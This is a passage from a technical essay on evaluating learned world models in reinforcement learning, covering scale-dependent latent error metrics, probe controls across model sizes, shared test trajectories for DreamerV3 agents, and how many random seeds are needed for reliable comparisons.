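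Errors in latent space are also hard to compare between models. If one encoder's outputs are ten times as large as another's, its squared errors are 100 times as large for equally good predictions. LRC removes this difference in scale but still depends on which information each encoder keeps.

Suppose a small model's latent state contains the cart's position and velocity, each with a variance of 1, and its rollouts predict each with a squared error of 0.1. Its LRC is 90%. A larger model predicts both equally well but also encodes two flickering background lights, which each have a variance of 1 and are impossible to predict. Its LRC is $1 - 2.2/4 = 45\%$, so it would seem much worse even though it predicts the cart just as well.

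### A protocol for comparing agents of different sizes

These problems all arise when comparing DreamerV3 at 12 million and 400 million parameters, because each agent trains its own encoder on data it collected itself. Retraining every size on one shared dataset removes the difference in data. The test trajectories should also be the same for every size. They should include random actions, play by a competent outside policy, and the action sequences that each agent's policy or planner prefers inside its own model, carried out in the real environment. The preferred sequences could reveal failures like LeWorldModel's on Reacher. Every model should be tested on the sequences chosen by all the agents, with results reported separately for each source.

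Probing both the encoded and the predicted latent states measures the errors in physical units. Suppose the small model's error in the cart's position grows from 1 centimetre at the start of a rollout to 6 centimetres after 30 steps, while the large model's grows from 2 centimetres to 4. The large model's latent state seems to represent position less precisely, or in a form that is harder for the probe to read, but its errors grow more slowly, which a single score would hide.

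The probes need controls at every model size. A wider latent state gives a probe more inputs, so a larger model could score higher on a probe just because it is wider. Probing an untrained model of the same size would show how much of the result comes from width, and reducing all the latent states to the same number of dimensions would be a second check. Each episode should go entirely into either the probe's training set or its test set, as in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's study, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A baseline that predicts no change also helps, since slow-moving variables are easy to predict.

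Evaluations should then run several fixed outside policies, ranging from poor to expert, inside each model and compare the order and size of the predicted returns with the real ones within each task. They should also retrain policies inside the frozen model, starting once from a random policy and once from a competent one, to test whether a policy can learn the task there or only maintain a skill it already has.

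The number of seeds matters more than it might seem. If Bao had trained only the third model, the energy correction would have looked no more useful than some random ones. In Francisco and colleagues' results, the narrowest latent state scored 0.065 higher at 10 steps than the middle one, with standard errors of 0.024 and 0.041. Treating the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

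$$\sqrt{0.024^2 + 0.041^2} \approx 0.048,$$

so the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. If it stayed the same size, it would take about 11 seeds per width to reach two standard errors. Most of the studies that test world models directly have used between one and five.
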